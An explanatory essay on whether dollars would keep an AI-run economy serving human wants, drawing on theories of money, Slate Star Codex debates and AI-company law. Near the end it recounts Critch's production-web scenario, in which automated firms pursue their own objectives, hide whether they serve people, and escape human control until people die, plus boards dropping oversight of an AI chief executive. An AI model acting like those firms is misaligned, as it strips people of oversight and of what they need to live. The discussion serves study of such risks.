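# Does money keep an AI economy tied to human values? Dollars, promises, compute, energy and force

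## What is money, and what gives a dollar its value?

Some people argue that an economy run by AI systems would have to keep serving people. They say that even if AIs did all the work, dollars would be worth having only because people want things, so any firm that wanted dollars would have to keep making what people want. Others think this misunderstands money, and that AIs could trade with one another, in dollars or something else, even if no person wanted the result.

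*Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex essay about companies with robot workers and robot owners, gives one version of the claim. In this version, the first corporations had to sell to humans and later ones sold to those corporations, so every corporation serves human demand directly or indirectly, accidents aside. On Astral Codex Ten, the blog's successor, a reader asked what the AIs' factories would produce if humans were poor. The reply was that they would produce goods that AIs need.

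In this argument, an economy is "tied to human values" in the narrow economic sense that what it produces depends on what people are willing to pay for. A mine digs iron ore because a steel mill buys it, the mill makes steel because a washing-machine factory buys it, and the factory makes machines because households buy them. Economists call the household's purchase final demand, meaning that the buyer wants the product for their own ends, not as an input to something else for sale. If households stop buying washing machines, the factory orders less steel and the mill orders less ore.

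This is a fairly thin notion of values. Wishes count in proportion to the money behind them, so a person with no money has no influence, and a dollar spent on cigarettes counts as much as a dollar spent on medicine. An economy could be tied to human spending and still be bad for most people.

### Barter and the functions of money

The usual explanation of money starts from barter, the direct swap of one good for another. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas imagine that Alex grows apples and wants chickens, while Rohit raises chickens and wants an electric toothbrush. If a third trader, Maya, has a toothbrush and wants apples, all three could gain by trading. But no two of them can make a deal, because Rohit doesn't want apples, Maya doesn't want chickens, and Alex doesn't want a toothbrush.

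Barter requires each trader to have what the other wants. Jevons gave this requirement its standard name, the "double coincidence," in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875).

Alex can swap his apples for Maya's toothbrush, which he does not want, and then trade the toothbrush to Rohit for chickens. The toothbrush briefly serves as a medium of exchange, something a trader accepts in order to pass it on rather than use it. But Alex has to know in advance what Rohit wants. In a market with thousands of strangers, he would do better to hold something that nearly everyone accepts. The first function of money is to serve as this widely accepted medium of exchange.

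Money is also a unit of account, which means people state prices and debts in it. Jevons pointed out that a market with 100 goods and no common unit has 4,950 exchange ratios (100 × 99 ÷ 2, one for each pair). He added that the ratios must all be consistent, or a sharp trader will profit by swapping one good for another until he is back to the first with more of it. If everyone quotes prices in one of the goods, 99 ratios are enough.

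The remaining function is to store value between a sale and a later purchase. Jevons's example is a Paris opera singer, Mademoiselle Zélie, who gave a concert in the Society Islands for a third of the takings. Her share was three pigs, 23 turkeys, 44 chickens, 5,000 coconuts and some fruit, which would have fetched about 4,000 francs in Paris. She could not eat it all or save it, and she had to feed the fruit to the livestock.

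One object need not serve all three functions. According to *The Credit Theory of Money* (Innes, 1914), merchants in medieval Germany wrote contracts in marks, which had no physical form, while the only coins in use for most of the period were pfennigs. Two AI systems could similarly quote prices in dollars and settle in something else, so widespread dollar prices would not prove that anyone was paying in dollars.

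### Three accounts of why people accept money

None of this explains why a trader would hand over useful goods for metal discs or bits of paper. Economists have given three main answers and still disagree.

The Austrian economist Carl Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), thought that money began as an ordinary good that happened to be easy to sell. Goods differ in what he called saleableness, measured by how much an owner loses when forced to sell at short notice. Someone selling corn or cotton in an organised market loses a few pence, while someone selling astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts may lose most of their value. So a trader who has something hard to sell, and cannot find a buyer offering what the trader wants, gains by swapping it for something easier to sell, even without wanting that thing.

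A few shrewd traders notice this first, and others see them prosper and copy them. Every trader who accepts a good in order to pass it on adds to the demand for it, which makes it even easier to sell. Eventually one or two goods, in most places silver and gold, become so much easier to sell than the rest that everybody routinely accepts them. Nobody had to plan this, and Menger insisted that money is in origin "a social, and not a state institution", although he granted that governments later improved it by coining metal and fixing standards.

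Menger's historical evidence is weaker than his logic. He relies mainly on the lack of any trustworthy record that rulers or assemblies invented money by decree, since he thought some people would have remembered it. The dollar is also hard to explain with his theory, because it is fiat money, meaning that the issuer will not redeem it for any good, and a dollar bill has no other use that could have made it popular in the first place.

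Habit can keep a money in use after the original reason for accepting it has gone. *Is Money Essential?* (Jiang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point more formally. It shows that it can be rational to give up something valuable for a useless token if there is a good enough chance of spending it later, at least where barter fails, promises do not bind and nobody can check everyone's trading record. But the model always has a second equilibrium in which nobody accepts the token because nobody expects anyone else to. Expectations can sustain a fiat money, but they do not explain why people settled on this token rather than another.

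Alfred Mitchell Innes, a British diplomat, thought that money is debt people are willing to pass around, and that theories tracing it to useful goods were mistaken. In his account, a sale exchanges a commodity for a credit. The buyer takes the goods and owes a debt, and the seller holds a claim on the buyer. The seller can use that claim to cancel a debt to the buyer, or pass it to a third person who owes the buyer money. Banks collect these claims and set them off against each other, so in practice any good credit will pay any debt. On this view, a merchant who pays with a signed bill issues money just as a government does.

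A dollar's value then depends on who owes it. Innes imagined taking five payment orders for the same sum to a New Orleans bank. They were drawn on the US Treasury's local office, a well-known local bank, a New York bank, a Chicago merchant and an obscure suburban tradesman. The banker would credit the first two at face value and pay various prices for the New York and Chicago orders, but would probably give nothing for the tradesman's unless the customer guaranteed it. *Money and Taxes* (Wray, 1998) recounts that Adam Smith noticed something similar in eighteenth-century Scotland, where some banks reserved the right to delay redeeming their notes for six months. Those notes typically traded about 4% below coin.

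Innes also had evidence against the view that the law decides what money is worth. For long periods, French bankers refused to treat a livre owed by the king as equal to a livre owed by a bank, whatever the legal tender laws required. John Maynard Keynes, reviewing an earlier essay by Innes, dismissed the credit theory as a "familiar fallacy" but was kinder about the historical research, according to New Money Hub's *Alfred Mitchell-Innes and the Credit Theory of Money*.

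In the third account, the state determines what counts as money. *The State Theory of Money* (Knapp, 1905) begins its first chapter with "Money is a creature of law." Georg Friedrich Knapp, a German economist, compared coins and notes to the tin disc that a theatre cloakroom hands out for a coat. It doesn't matter what the disc is made of, as long as the cloakroom will honour it. For Knapp, a state's money is whatever its pay offices accept, whoever issued it, so banknotes count as money once the tax collector takes them.

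The American economist Abba Lerner explained the mechanism in 1947, in a passage that Wray quotes at length. Lerner argued that declaring something to be money achieves nothing, but that if the state accepts it for taxes, "the trick is done". Everyone who owes tax then has a reason to want it, and everyone else will take it because they know the taxpayers will. This fills the gap in Menger's account rather well. Jevons doubted that even the most powerful government could make its subjects use a worthless substance if they had no other motive for accepting it, and a tax bill gives them one.

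The American colonies issued paper money that they would not redeem for years but accepted at full value for local taxes. Smith thought this gave the paper extra value, and that how much depended on the amount of paper relative to the taxes due. Most colonies issued far too much, and their paper lost value. Pennsylvania issued less, and by Smith's account its paper never fell below the value of the gold and silver that had circulated there before.

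Ludwig von Mises, a fierce opponent of the state theory, called the idea that money is a creature of the state "clearly untenable" in *The Theory of Money and Credit*, and pointed to the long record of governments failing to dictate terms to markets. That record is evidence against the view that rulers can fix the value of money by decree, but it seems to me to have no force against Lerner, who said that decrees do not work.

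Lerner's argument rests on tax collection, not decrees, and he admitted that it can fail when a state falls into chaos and people turn to cigarettes or foreign notes. He also limited his claim to the present, "whatever may have been the history of gold". Menger was mostly explaining how money could begin, and Lerner why a modern currency keeps its value, so both could be right. Innes's and Knapp's views are even closer to each other, since Innes wrote that the public redeems government coins and notes by paying taxes with them. Hockett (2021), in *Social-Contractarian Money*, combines their views by describing money as both the token of an obligation and the authorised means of discharging it.

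The differences matter more when the traders are AIs. If Menger is right, AIs would gradually adopt whatever is easiest to resell in the markets they use, so they would use dollars only while most of their trading partners accept them. If Innes is right, any AI that other traders trust to pay its debts could issue its own money without gold or a government. If Knapp and Lerner are right, AI-run firms would need dollars as long as a government can make them pay taxes in dollars.

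### Where dollars come from

Most dollars are entries in bank accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* (2026) defines the narrow money supply, M1, as currency, demand deposits and other liquid deposits. M1 was about $19.0 trillion in November 2025, according to FRED's *Reference Tables Monetary Sections and Aggregates*. Currency made up $2.3 trillion of that, or about an eighth, according to YCharts' *US Currency Component of M1 Money Supply* (2025), and deposits made up the rest.

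Commercial banks create most of those deposits by lending. *Money creation in the modern economy*, by the Bank of England economists McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), explains that a bank creates a new deposit when it makes a loan. Many people think instead that banks lend out savings they have already taken in. The paper is about Britain, but American banks lend in the same way.

When a bank grants a $300,000 mortgage, it records the loan as an asset and adds $300,000 to the borrower's account, which is a debt the bank owes the borrower. No saver's balance goes down, so the loan adds $300,000 to the money in the economy.

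The borrower then pays the seller of the house, who uses another bank. The first bank deletes the deposit and the second bank credits the seller. The banks settle the payment with reserves, which are balances they hold at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Wray reports that the economist Hyman Minsky described this arrangement as a pyramid, in which the public uses the debts of banks as money and banks use the debts of the Federal Reserve. As the borrower pays off the mortgage, each repayment destroys some of the money that the loan created.

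Banks cannot do this without limit. They need borrowers who will probably repay, and they need reserves when their customers pay people at other banks. The central bank influences how much banks lend, mainly by setting interest rates. It can also add money directly by buying assets such as government bonds, which is called quantitative easing.

A deposit is a bank's promise to hand over notes on request, send payments to other banks, and accept the deposit as payment for what the customer owes it. A dollar note is a stranger sort of promise, because the Federal Reserve will not exchange it for gold or anything else. But the holder can count on the government to accept it for taxes.

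Wray quotes Minsky's observation that bank deposits have value partly because many borrowers need them to repay their loans. A firm that owes a bank a million dollars wants dollars whether or not anyone at the firm wants to consume anything. This challenges the claim that dollars are worth having only because people want things. A defender of the claim can reply that the bank's shareholders and the government will spend the money on what people want, and today that is broadly true. But that depends on who owns the banks and who runs the government, and nothing about the dollar itself guarantees it.

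### What makes a good suitable as money

Traders who did not want to rely on banks or governments could go back to commodity money, which is a useful good or a claim redeemable for a fixed amount of one. Jevons's chapter *Qualities of the Material of Money* puts usefulness first among the properties such a good needs, since people must have a reason to want it before it becomes money. Most goods that people have tried lack at least one of the other, more practical properties.

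| Property | What it means | Goods that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Storable | It does not rot, rust or evaporate | Eggs, dried codfish |
| Divisible | The pieces are worth as much as the whole | Furs, timber |
| Uniform | Equal weights have equal value | Precious stones |
| Portable | It packs a convenient amount of value into its weight | Iron (a ton of it for £5 in Jevons's day) |
| Easy to verify | Ordinary people can tell it from an imitation | Precious stones again |
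| Steady in supply | Its value does not lurch about | Perishable foods, which nobody can stockpile |

Gold does well on nearly all of these. A goldsmith could melt pieces of gold back together for a halfpenny an ounce or less, and sending gold from London to Paris in the 1870s cost about 0.4% of its value, including insurance. Gold does worst on small change, because a gold penny would have weighed half a grain, about a thirtieth of a gram.

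Jevons complained that earlier writers had treated every property on such lists as always equally important. Coins that pass from hand to hand must be portable and easy to recognise. For a unit used in long contracts, portability matters much less than stable value. If the unit's value changes between signing and payment, one side loses.

If gold sits in a vault and traders pay each other with paper receipts for it, nobody needs to weigh, test or carry the metal. But somebody has to guard the vault and hand over the gold when a stranger presents a receipt, so a commodity money traded through receipts also depends on a promise.

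## Why might dollars keep an automated economy working for people?

Scott Alexander gave the fullest argument that dollars would keep an automated economy working for people, though he was trying to imagine an economy that didn't. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he discussed *Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson predicts that emulated human minds, or ems, will do almost all the work because companies can copy them like software. Alexander thought the economy could move even further away from people. He wrote that it needs them "only as laborers, investors, and consumers", and that companies could gain efficiency by replacing them in each role until none were left. In what he called an ascended economy, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies, which would make goods for other algorithm-run companies.

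Many readers doubted that this could happen, and Alexander partly came to agree. In a follow-up essay on Slate Star Codex, he still worried about the ascended economy but argued that, barring accidents, a person would still be at the end of every chain of sales and every chain of ownership. The essay drew nearly 400 comments, and some commenters made this argument better than he did.

### From the first company to the last

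Alexander reasoned that because the first companies had only people to sell to, every later company also depends on people, at least indirectly. Two companies that sold only to each other would be an exception, but he could not see who would set them up, since a rich person could afford to but would gain nothing from it.

This argument works like a proof by induction, but it has a gap because it explains only how each company found its first customers, and companies change customers. In Alexander's example, a battery company starts out supplying family cars and later supplies trucks that haul raw materials between other companies. A commenter called Art asked what had changed, since the haulage company was presumably still moving things that people would eventually buy. He may well have been right, but it is easier to see why by looking at where each company's money comes from now, rather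 than how the company started.

Suppose a grocer, a truck maker and a battery maker have no employees, and each owns the farms, mines and power plants it needs. The grocer runs 100 electric trucks and replaces two a month at $50,000 each. Each truck contains a $20,000 battery.

| Firm | Buyer | Monthly sales | Spent on other firms' goods | Left for owners and taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery maker | Truck maker | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
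| Truck maker | Grocer | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Grocer | Households | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The last column adds up to $1 million, the amount households spend. A payment from one firm to another adds to one firm's sales and the other's costs, so it cancels out. All the money anyone can take out of these three firms comes from people buying groceries.

If households stop paying, orders dry up all the way back to the battery maker, which has never dealt with a household.

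Even a small drop in grocery sales causes a much larger drop in the battery maker's sales. If people buy 10% less food, the grocer needs only 90 of its 100 trucks. It can wait about five months for the ten spare ones to wear out before it orders another, and meanwhile the battery maker sells nothing. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

It makes little difference if the two suppliers also trade with each other. Suppose the battery maker spends 10 cents of every dollar it earns on trucks, while the truck maker still spends 40 cents of every dollar on batteries. If the grocer drops out, a dollar of truck sales leads to 40 cents of battery sales, which lead to 4 cents of truck sales, and the next round adds less than a fifth of a cent of truck sales. The two firms could keep each other going only by spending everything they earned on each other, which would leave nothing for the owners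 or the tax collector. Owners who never wanted their money back might accept that, but most business owners want to spend their profits.

### Two firms that buy only from each other

Alexander did describe such a pair, in which one company makes mining robots from steel and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will accept the other's product as payment if the price is low enough, so in principle they could keep trading until they filled the universe with steel and robots.

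The commenter HeelBearCub objected that neither company in this story is trying to make a profit. If they were, they would see that trading with each other earned them nothing and was riskier than doing nothing. Another commenter, Leonard, suggested treating the pair as a single company. The prices they charge each other then disappear from the accounts, and the only income left comes from sales to outsiders. If they expanded without limit, steel and robots would become extremely cheap and that income would shrink. Leonard asked why an investor would put money into a business whose profits fell every year, when almost anything else would pay better.

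A commenter called Doctor Mist compared the two companies to the islanders of Scilly, who supposedly scrape a living by taking in each other's washing. Anomaly UK replied that mining, unlike washing, leaves something behind, so the companies could be getting richer as measured in steel. RCF asked which of them wants steel for its own sake. The steel company wants to sell it, and the robot company wants to make robots out of it.

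Whether dollars keep an automated economy working for people seems to depend mainly on whether its companies are run to earn money for their owners to spend. If they are, a closed loop of companies producing only for each other wastes the owners' capital, and the owners will shut it down. But if a company is programmed to pile up steel, falling profits are no reason for it to stop, as long as it can still get the energy and parts it needs.

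### Stockholders of last resort

Alexander made the same argument about shares. One investment fund may own a company, and another fund may own that fund, but somebody had to put up the money for the first company. So the chain of owners should eventually end in people, whom he called "the stockholders of last resort". He was unsure of this and added "is this right?" in brackets.

When a reader asked why the rich would hand over power to AIs, Alexander answered that they would let an AI be chief executive but keep the stock themselves, because the stock is where the money is. On this view, a company could automate every decision and still pay its profits to people.

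The Slate Star Codex commenter onyomi added that, as the law stands, only people can ultimately own things, so even if an algorithm decides where steel goes, the steel still belongs to somebody. Owners who found their investment algorithm endlessly trading steel and robots with someone else's would redirect it, because people spend money only on things they want, and nobody wants that trade to go on forever.

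A company could try to escape its shareholders' control by buying all its own shares. Leonard pointed out that American law already deals with this by denying votes and dividends to shares that a company holds in itself. If those shares could vote, a chief executive could use the shareholders' own money to outvote them.

Another commenter, Luke the CIA stooge, compared a company with no owner to an abandoned gold mine that was somehow still producing gold. Luke argued that property law protects owners, so such a company would have no protection, and dozens of rivals with equally good technology would race to take it over. The argument is clever, but it rests on two doubtful assumptions. John Schilling observed that Harvard and the Catholic Church hold a great deal of property without any human owner, and Psmith thought that a firm able to run itself could probably also defend itself.

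Ownership matters for income as well as control. In Hanson's future, employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so wages fall to roughly the cost of running the hardware, and people cannot compete. Yet people who have saved become enormously rich, because their investments grow with the economy. Hanson still described them as marginalized. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, found that a bizarre word for people enjoying "a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments".

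The three firms in the example also depend on households having money to spend. The firms pay no wages, so households can spend $1 million on groceries each month only if the $1 million in the last column comes back to them as dividends or government payments. If that money went to someone who did not spend it, households would run out of dollars and stop buying groceries.

### Does it have to be dollars?

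The case so far would work just as well with euros or gold coins, provided that people owned them. An automated economy would probably still use money of some kind. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that even if AIs could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, many separate traders would still need prices to convey information. Money would become unnecessary only if a single AI system planned the whole economy.

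A commenter called SUT argued that the dollar helps voters control the economy. Democratic governments can tax and regulate businesses as long as those businesses gain more from taking part in the official US economy than the taxes and rules cost them. If government debt destroyed confidence in the dollar, world trade might move to cryptocurrency, which is digital money that no government issues. Voters would then lose control of the economy just as AIs were about to take it over. SUT therefore thought that keeping the dollar's credit rating high mattered more than even worthy long-term spending such as universal preschool.

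Aegeus was unconvinced. A business that lost faith in the dollar would try the euro, the pound or the yen before Bitcoin, and Microsoft would still have to obey American law even if it held only Chinese yuan. Schilling added that the United States can freeze foreigners' dollars only because the money sits in American banks or passes through them.

Aegeus and Schilling are right that the power comes from courts and banks, not from the name of the currency, but the choice of currency affects whether a firm needs a bank. Most dollars are bank deposits, so a firm that wants to hold a large sum in dollars usually needs a bank, and governments can give orders to banks. A firm can hold cryptocurrency without a bank. So a narrower version of SUT's worry still holds. If trade moved from dollars to euros, European governments would gain some of the leverage that the US government lost, whereas a move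 to cryptocurrency could leave all governments with less.

### Whose wants count?

Alexander acknowledged that some buyers might not be human. For example, a philanthropist could set up a charity that ran itself and only paid for mathematical research. He reasoned that if the charity held 0.1% of the money, it would have about 0.1% of the influence over what the economy produced, and human wants would account for the rest.

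This needs two corrections. First, a buyer's influence depends on how much it spends, since a billionaire who hoards cash orders no trucks. Second, a buyer's share of the wealth can change. Suppose investments return 5% a year, people spend all their returns, and the charity reinvests all of its own. People's wealth stays the same while the charity's doubles about every 14 years, so a charity that started with 0.1% of the total would own as much as everyone else combined after about 142 years, or after ten years if capital doubled every year. It could then spend the money on mathematicians, or on machines that do mathematics, and the economy would be working largely for the charity.

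The same rule applies among people. Mark Lu, a commenter, accepted that humans would ultimately own the automated corporations, but thought the owners would be the 0.001% of people (about 80,000 today) who had invented them or invested early. Alexander's argument doesn't rule this out, because every chain of sales would still end in a human buyer. The owners would still want security, infrastructure and scientific research, so there would be plenty to produce. In the example, the truck maker might build armoured limousines for them while the grocer stopped delivering to most of the country.

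Onyomi thought that if most people could not afford robot labour, they could still hire and trade with one another, and would be worse off only through envy. But they would need land and materials to work with, and other commenters pointed out that the rich might buy up the mines and farmland and leave everyone else to live with the pollution.

Simon, a commenter, gave a more general reason for optimism. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep its price and profit more, or cut its price so that customers benefit. Somebody gains either way, and he argued that a series of steps that each make people richer cannot leave them poorer.

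This is mostly right about total wealth, as long as people own the firms, but some people can still lose. If a company replaces workers who earned $500,000 between them and its owners gain $600,000, human wealth rises by $100,000 even though the workers have lost their whole income. Simon himself worried that once production no longer needed people at all, they could get richer only at one another's expense, which he expected to be bad for politics and morals.

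Alexander suggested that governments or charities might address inequality by giving every citizen a few shares. Saal, another commenter, doubted that this would last, because owners who supported the public would lose out to foreign competitors who did not. This objection is weaker than it looks, since a dividend costs a company the same whether it goes to an ordinary citizen or a rich one. But a competitor that paid no dividends and reinvested everything might well outgrow companies that paid them, and then widely held shares would not be enough to keep most of the economy in human hands.

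Even generous owners might struggle to find uses for so much output. Alexander thought that if the economy grew far faster than the population, it might end up supplying glacier water from Pluto to people who could not think of anything better to buy. The commenter blacktrance did not consider this wasteful, because people would have chosen to spend their own wealth that way. Another commenter replied that the spending of whoever happens to be rich is unlikely to do the most good.

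People might also dislike the world that all this buying produced. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson treated his disagreement with Alexander as partly about values. He said Alexander dislikes civilisation's drift away from how our forager ancestors lived, and does not think that greater numbers, comfort and lifespan make up for it. Sales figures cannot settle that dispute, because people can pay for each change and still regret the combined result.

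### Harms that nobody pays for

Prices leave out some things that people care about. If the battery maker dumps acid in a river, it harms the people downstream but doesn't pay for the damage. Economists call this an externality. The grocer gets cheaper trucks, shoppers get slightly cheaper food, and the battery maker earns more by polluting. However badly the people downstream want a clean river, their wishes don't affect what the battery maker does unless someone can charge it for the damage or forbid the dumping.

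Alexander noted that companies run by humans already wreck forests and capture their regulators, but he expected automation to make this problem worse. An automated company would have only the scruples its programmers gave it. If it was clever enough, it would look for a loophole in a ban on paving over the Amazon.

One reader, Russell, thought customers would hold such companies back. He said he would not use a taxi service run by an amoral algorithm. Another commenter, Anon, answered that most people would if it was cheaper, and that many people who object to factory farming still buy the meat. Shoppers do sometimes boycott a company, but they have to know what it has done, and they often don't when there are several firms between them and the damage.

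Owners are not entirely safe either. Alexander imagined a company that would destroy South America to make money, even though this would kill many of its shareholders, because its instructions were only to raise the value of its shares. Sensible owners would want to write better instructions, but having a right to the profits does not give them the skill to do so.

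## How could the economy drift away from people while still using dollars?

The argument that dollars keep the economy tied to people assumes that companies earn money for human owners, who then spend it. That could stop being true even if every company still used dollars. Companies might produce only for one another, or nobody might own them. Funds that never spend might outgrow owners who do, and people who lose their wages might have little to spend.

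### Closed loops that form by accident

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that he thought nobody would finance a closed loop on purpose, but he worried that companies like his steel and mining-robot pair might form one by accident. He could not say how likely this was in a real economy, which is far more complicated than his example, but he guessed that it would only need to happen once.

His example of an accidental loop was a book on fly genetics. Two online sellers let software set their prices. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so both prices rose with each update until the book was listed at more than $20 million. Nobody bought it, so the mistake used up no paper or labour. Two companies that traded steel for robots would have to keep digging, smelting and building, which is much harder to do by accident.

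For one thing, robots wear out. Suppose a mining robot yields 10 tonnes of steel a year and lasts five years, and building another takes 40 tonnes. Four robots then produce enough steel over their lives for five new ones, so the loop can grow. But if robots last less than four years, each generation is smaller than the last and the loop dies out.

Robots also contain things other than steel. In this example, each robot leaves a surplus of 10 tonnes of steel, which would sell for $7,000 at $700 a tonne. If the chips, motors and electricity for a new robot cost more than that, the companies cannot maintain their number of robots without outside money. If they sell steel to pay for chips, they depend on outside buyers and the loop is no longer closed. To avoid trading with outsiders, they would need their own chip factories and power stations, and everything those need. A closed loop would therefore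 have to contain a large part of an industrial economy, which two companies are unlikely to build by accident.

Alexander also described a slower accident. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a shopper, and each slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine might end up doing something that no shopper would pay for. If each company wasted 1% of what it received, only about 37% would reach the shopper. Normally a buyer who gets the wrong thing stops paying for it, which limits how far errors build up. That safeguard is weaker when the buyer is a program that cannot detect the error.

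His example was a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He was not sure which human's needs this served, but it probably served the traders, who would keep the profits. Even if the platforms were useless to everyone else, an economy that wastes money on behalf of rich people is still producing for someone.

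An owner who loses money on a closed loop has good reason to shut it down, so the loop is more likely to last if it has no owner.

### Companies that nobody owns

Something that nobody owns can already control a big company. A foundation has no shareholders, and one Danish foundation controls about three quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The people on its board can change what it does. If software replaced them, it might go on pursuing the foundation's stated purpose long after everyone had stopped caring about that purpose.

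The law partly limits this. In the United States, private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year on charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can take a charity to court for misusing its money. A foundation that only swapped steel for robots would soon be in legal trouble if someone enforced the rules.

Companies can also own one another. In Delaware, the legal home of more than a million businesses, a company cannot vote its own shares, and neither can another company in which it holds most of the votes. If four companies each owned 30% of each of the others, people would own only 10% of each. No company would have a majority in any other, so the rule would not obviously apply, though a court might look past the formal structure and apply it anyway. The four managements could then re-elect each other indefinitely, whatever the human shareholders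 wanted. Japanese business groups used milder versions of this for decades to protect managers from takeovers.

The effect on income depends on how much the companies pay out. If they pay out everything, people still receive all the profits, because each company passes on the dividends it gets from the others. But if each company pays out half its income and keeps the rest, people get only about 9 cents of every dollar of profit, compared with 50 cents if they owned the companies outright. So people can have a legal claim to everything, in dollars, and still receive very little of it.

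The managers in this example are human, and Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human. The rules for other kinds of company are looser. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that several states already have no clear legal bar to a company run by an AI. John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, is chief executive of Norm Ai. In July 2026 he and Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed a new type of company, the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC.

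An AI agent would run the AIC's daily affairs. The company could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, under a state-supervised trial scheme. Stan noted that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and that Nay's firm is building it, so neither is neutral about the idea.

Each AIC would have one member, either a person or a corporation. If the member is a person, the AIC has an owner, just as a shop does when its owner hires a manager. But if the member were one of the four companies in the example, people would ultimately have very few votes over the AIC.

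Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Legal personhood is the status that lets people and companies own things and go to court. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

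These bans on AI personhood could easily miss the problem, because an AI that is not a legal person can still make all the decisions for a company that is one. Oklahoma's bill would not change the status of existing corporations, according to BillTrack50. A bill before the Ohio Legislature goes further and would bar any AI from serving as an officer, director or manager. Every board would then have human directors, but a director who signs whatever the software recommends is not much of a safeguard. *The Rights Monster* (2026), by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, opposes AI personhood altogether and also recommends control by natural persons, which is a better target than personhood alone.

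*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for giving AI-run companies a clear legal form, the "A-corp", which would have human owners. One objection is that A-corps would speed up the loss of human control. The paper replies that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, and that the returns have to go somewhere. It adds that a human owner would not want an A-corp's assets to pay for the AI's private goals. That is a good reply as long as the owner can see what the company is doing.

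This may be hard with thousands of companies. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank worries about who will pay for the damage that AI entities cause. Creating an entity would cost almost nothing, so owners could split their business among many of them, each with little money for anyone who sued it. The human owners would get the profits and avoid the losses, so an economy could treat other people badly even if every company in it ultimately had human owners.

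### Funds that never spend

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a much larger loop in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other. They cover materials, property, construction, utilities and advanced manufacturing, so together they can build almost anything. Critch called this network the production web. Unlike Alexander's steel and robot companies, it contains enough industries to manage without outside suppliers.

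At first the web sells people plenty of goods at very low prices, which makes an antitrust case hard to bring because American courts mostly look at harm to consumers. But the companies actually pursue whatever objectives happened to produce good results when their software was trained, roughly "maximizing production". Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time people are sure the companies aren't serving them, they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

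In one version of the story, the companies abandon banks for digital currencies because banks are too slow. In another, the banks automate too, and the companies stay with them. Governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are spending and why. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and earn more dollars from exports, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Everybody dies in both versions, and Critch told both to show that the choice of payment system doesn't change the result.

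Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thought Critch's argument was missing a step. He agreed that competition pushes companies to invest efficiently, but said this doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. A company that works for its shareholders will automate everything, join the web and produce as cheaply as any rival, and it can still hand over the profits when the shareholders ask. He wanted to know why the shareholders in Critch's story end up with nothing.

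Critch answered that companies whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to beat companies whose owners want something else. Suppose human owners and machine-run funds both earn 20% a year. The funds reinvest everything, but the owners spend 4 percentage points of their return, so their wealth grows by 16% a year. After 50 years, the ratio of the owners' wealth to the funds' wealth is (1.16 ÷ 1.20)^50, or about 18%, of what it was at the start.

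People's wealth would have grown about 1,670-fold, so they would hardly be poor. If they started with 99% of all wealth, they would still have about 95%. The funds would take around 136 years to catch up, and after that most of the economy would be building things that weren't for any particular person.

Carl Shulman, also an AI researcher, had already argued that patient people can avoid most of this loss. He imagined two civilisations expanding through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can send out self-copying probes almost as quickly as the Locusts, and wait until there are no more galaxies within reach before turning their resources to happy lives. Carrying the instructions for that later change might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, so when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians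 would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Robin Hanson agreed in reply, but thought that waiting this long would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

Living people have to spend some money to live, but they don't need to spend 4% of a fortune that is growing 16% a year. The table shows what happens in the same example if they spend a smaller share and the funds still spend nothing.

| What human owners spend each year | Human wealth relative to the funds', after 50 years |
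|---|---|
| 4% of their wealth | 18% of the starting ratio |
| 1% of their wealth | 66% |
| 4% of their starting wealth, rising by 10% a year | 61% |
| 4% of their starting wealth, never rising | 80% |

In the third row, people spend 117 times as much after 50 years as at the start, and the ratio never falls below 60%, however long they continue. So the bad result in the first row comes mostly from assuming that people keep spending the same share of their wealth no matter how rich they get.

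The 20% return has little effect on the ratio. If both sides earned 5% and people still spent 4 percentage points of it, the ratio would fall to about 14%, though people would be only 64% richer after 50 years instead of 1,670 times as rich. Taxes affect the ratio much more. If the government took a fifth of the funds' returns, the funds would also grow by 16% a year, and the ratio would stay the same.

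Critch would dispute the assumption that both sides earn the same return. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would not do this, but they fail to agree on a limit. If holding the meetings lowered a company's annual return to 18% while its rivals earned 20%, its wealth relative to theirs would fall to about 43% of its starting level after 50 years, even if its owners spent nothing.

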